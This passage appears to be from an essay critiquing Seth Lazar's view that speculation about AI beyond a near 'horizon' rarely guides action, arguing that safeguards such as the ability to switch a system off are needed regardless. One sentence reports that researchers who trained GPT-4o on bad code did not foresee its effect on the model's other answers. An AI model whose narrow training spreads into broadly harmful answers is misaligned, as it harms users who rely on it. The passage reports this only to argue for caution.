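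Lazar thinks speculation beyond the horizon is unlikely to support any particular action, and that people will usually do better to wait for evidence. He compares forecasting the results of unlimited scientific progress to predicting what someone would do with infinite wishes from a genie. He says such thinking can be fun and does not want to ban it, but he calls it "probably, in general, a bad strategy".

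If developers decide which future risks to consider by looking at present systems, they will leave out abilities that those systems seem unlikely to gain, and will devote no resources to them. They will then in effect be assuming an upper limit on AI capabilities, which capability caution warns against.

Lazar would deny this, with some justification. His horizon is a limit on what people can usefully say about AI, not on what AI can do, and he writes that it is hard to place "any upper bound" on what the present approach will achieve.

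In practice the two are easy to confuse, and Lazar's own history of the field shows why. He recalls that in mid-2022 people commonly described AI as a patchwork of narrow, brittle skills, and many thought that real command of language would require human-level general intelligence. An ethicist who set the horizon by that description would have left out the chatbots that hundreds of millions of people were using within a couple of years. A horizon based on the design limits Lazar saw in early language models would also have been out of date by the end of 2024, after reasoning models had appeared.

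The horizon is probably useful for deciding how much detail to put in a story, but not for deciding which safeguards a system needs. A 40-page account of life under an AI of unknown design will mostly be fiction. But a developer can decline to guess what a far more capable model would do and still make sure that someone can switch it off. Whoever draws the horizon should put a date on it and redraw it when a new kind of system arrives, as with any other result based on current models.

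### Is transformative AI within sight?

Lazar ends with the hardest case, "transformative AI", meaning AI that rapidly and radically changes nearly every part of society and has unprecedented abilities whose effects are hard to anticipate in detail. He suspects that it lies within the horizon after all, though he thinks reasonable people can disagree.

He starts from the premise that there is a real chance such AI will arrive within about ten years. If it comes that soon, its basic design will probably resemble that of present systems at least as much as DeepSeek's R1, a reasoning model from 2025, resembles GPT-2. Today's leading companies will probably build it, so people who can influence those companies can influence it. States, markets and other large social structures will probably also be similar enough when it arrives that people can make sensible projections now.

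Lazar suggests three ways to proceed. The safest is to take a company's vision and look for what is missing. A company could build a superintelligence that is perfectly safe and obedient and still leave voters with no control over their common life, so Lazar thinks companies should have to explain how the public would govern it. A bolder approach is to find the assumptions that transformative AI would break. Political theorists, for example, mostly assume that persons are roughly equal in ability and cannot copy themselves or merge, which might not be true of software. The boldest is to build a theory for the new world, as long as it includes an account of how we would get there.

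He also hopes people can prepare something like standard operating procedures, which they could adapt at short notice. This aim is modest, and such procedures would be useful even if the details turned out wrong.

A critic could object to the definition on the grounds that if the effects of transformative AI are hard to anticipate in detail, it is odd to count a world with transformative AI among those we can reasonably understand. Lazar can reply that we may understand such a world in outline without knowing the details. But then his projections will also be in outline, and Nordmann would ask whether they can guide any action that we wouldn't take anyway.

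The comparison between R1 and GPT-2 is also less reassuring than Lazar suggests. The two models share a basic design, but OpenAI misjudged how people would use such models even though it knew GPT-2 better than anyone. Similarly, the researchers who trained GPT-4o on bad code did not foresee how this would affect its other answers. Knowing how a system is built gives much less foresight about its effects than Lazar's argument requires.

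The assumption about society is even weaker, because transformative AI would by definition change the institutions that Lazar treats as fixed. His projections may be good for the first months and then get steadily worse.

Lazar reduces the dispute to whether transformative AI will come from systems like today's and whether the world will look much as it does now when it arrives. He answers yes to both, and says that anyone who answers no should regard this sort of anticipation as neither feasible nor urgent. The claim about urgency doesn't follow. If an unfamiliar kind of AI arrived in an unfamiliar world, people would be less able to plan for it in detail, but they would have at least as much need of ways to stop it.
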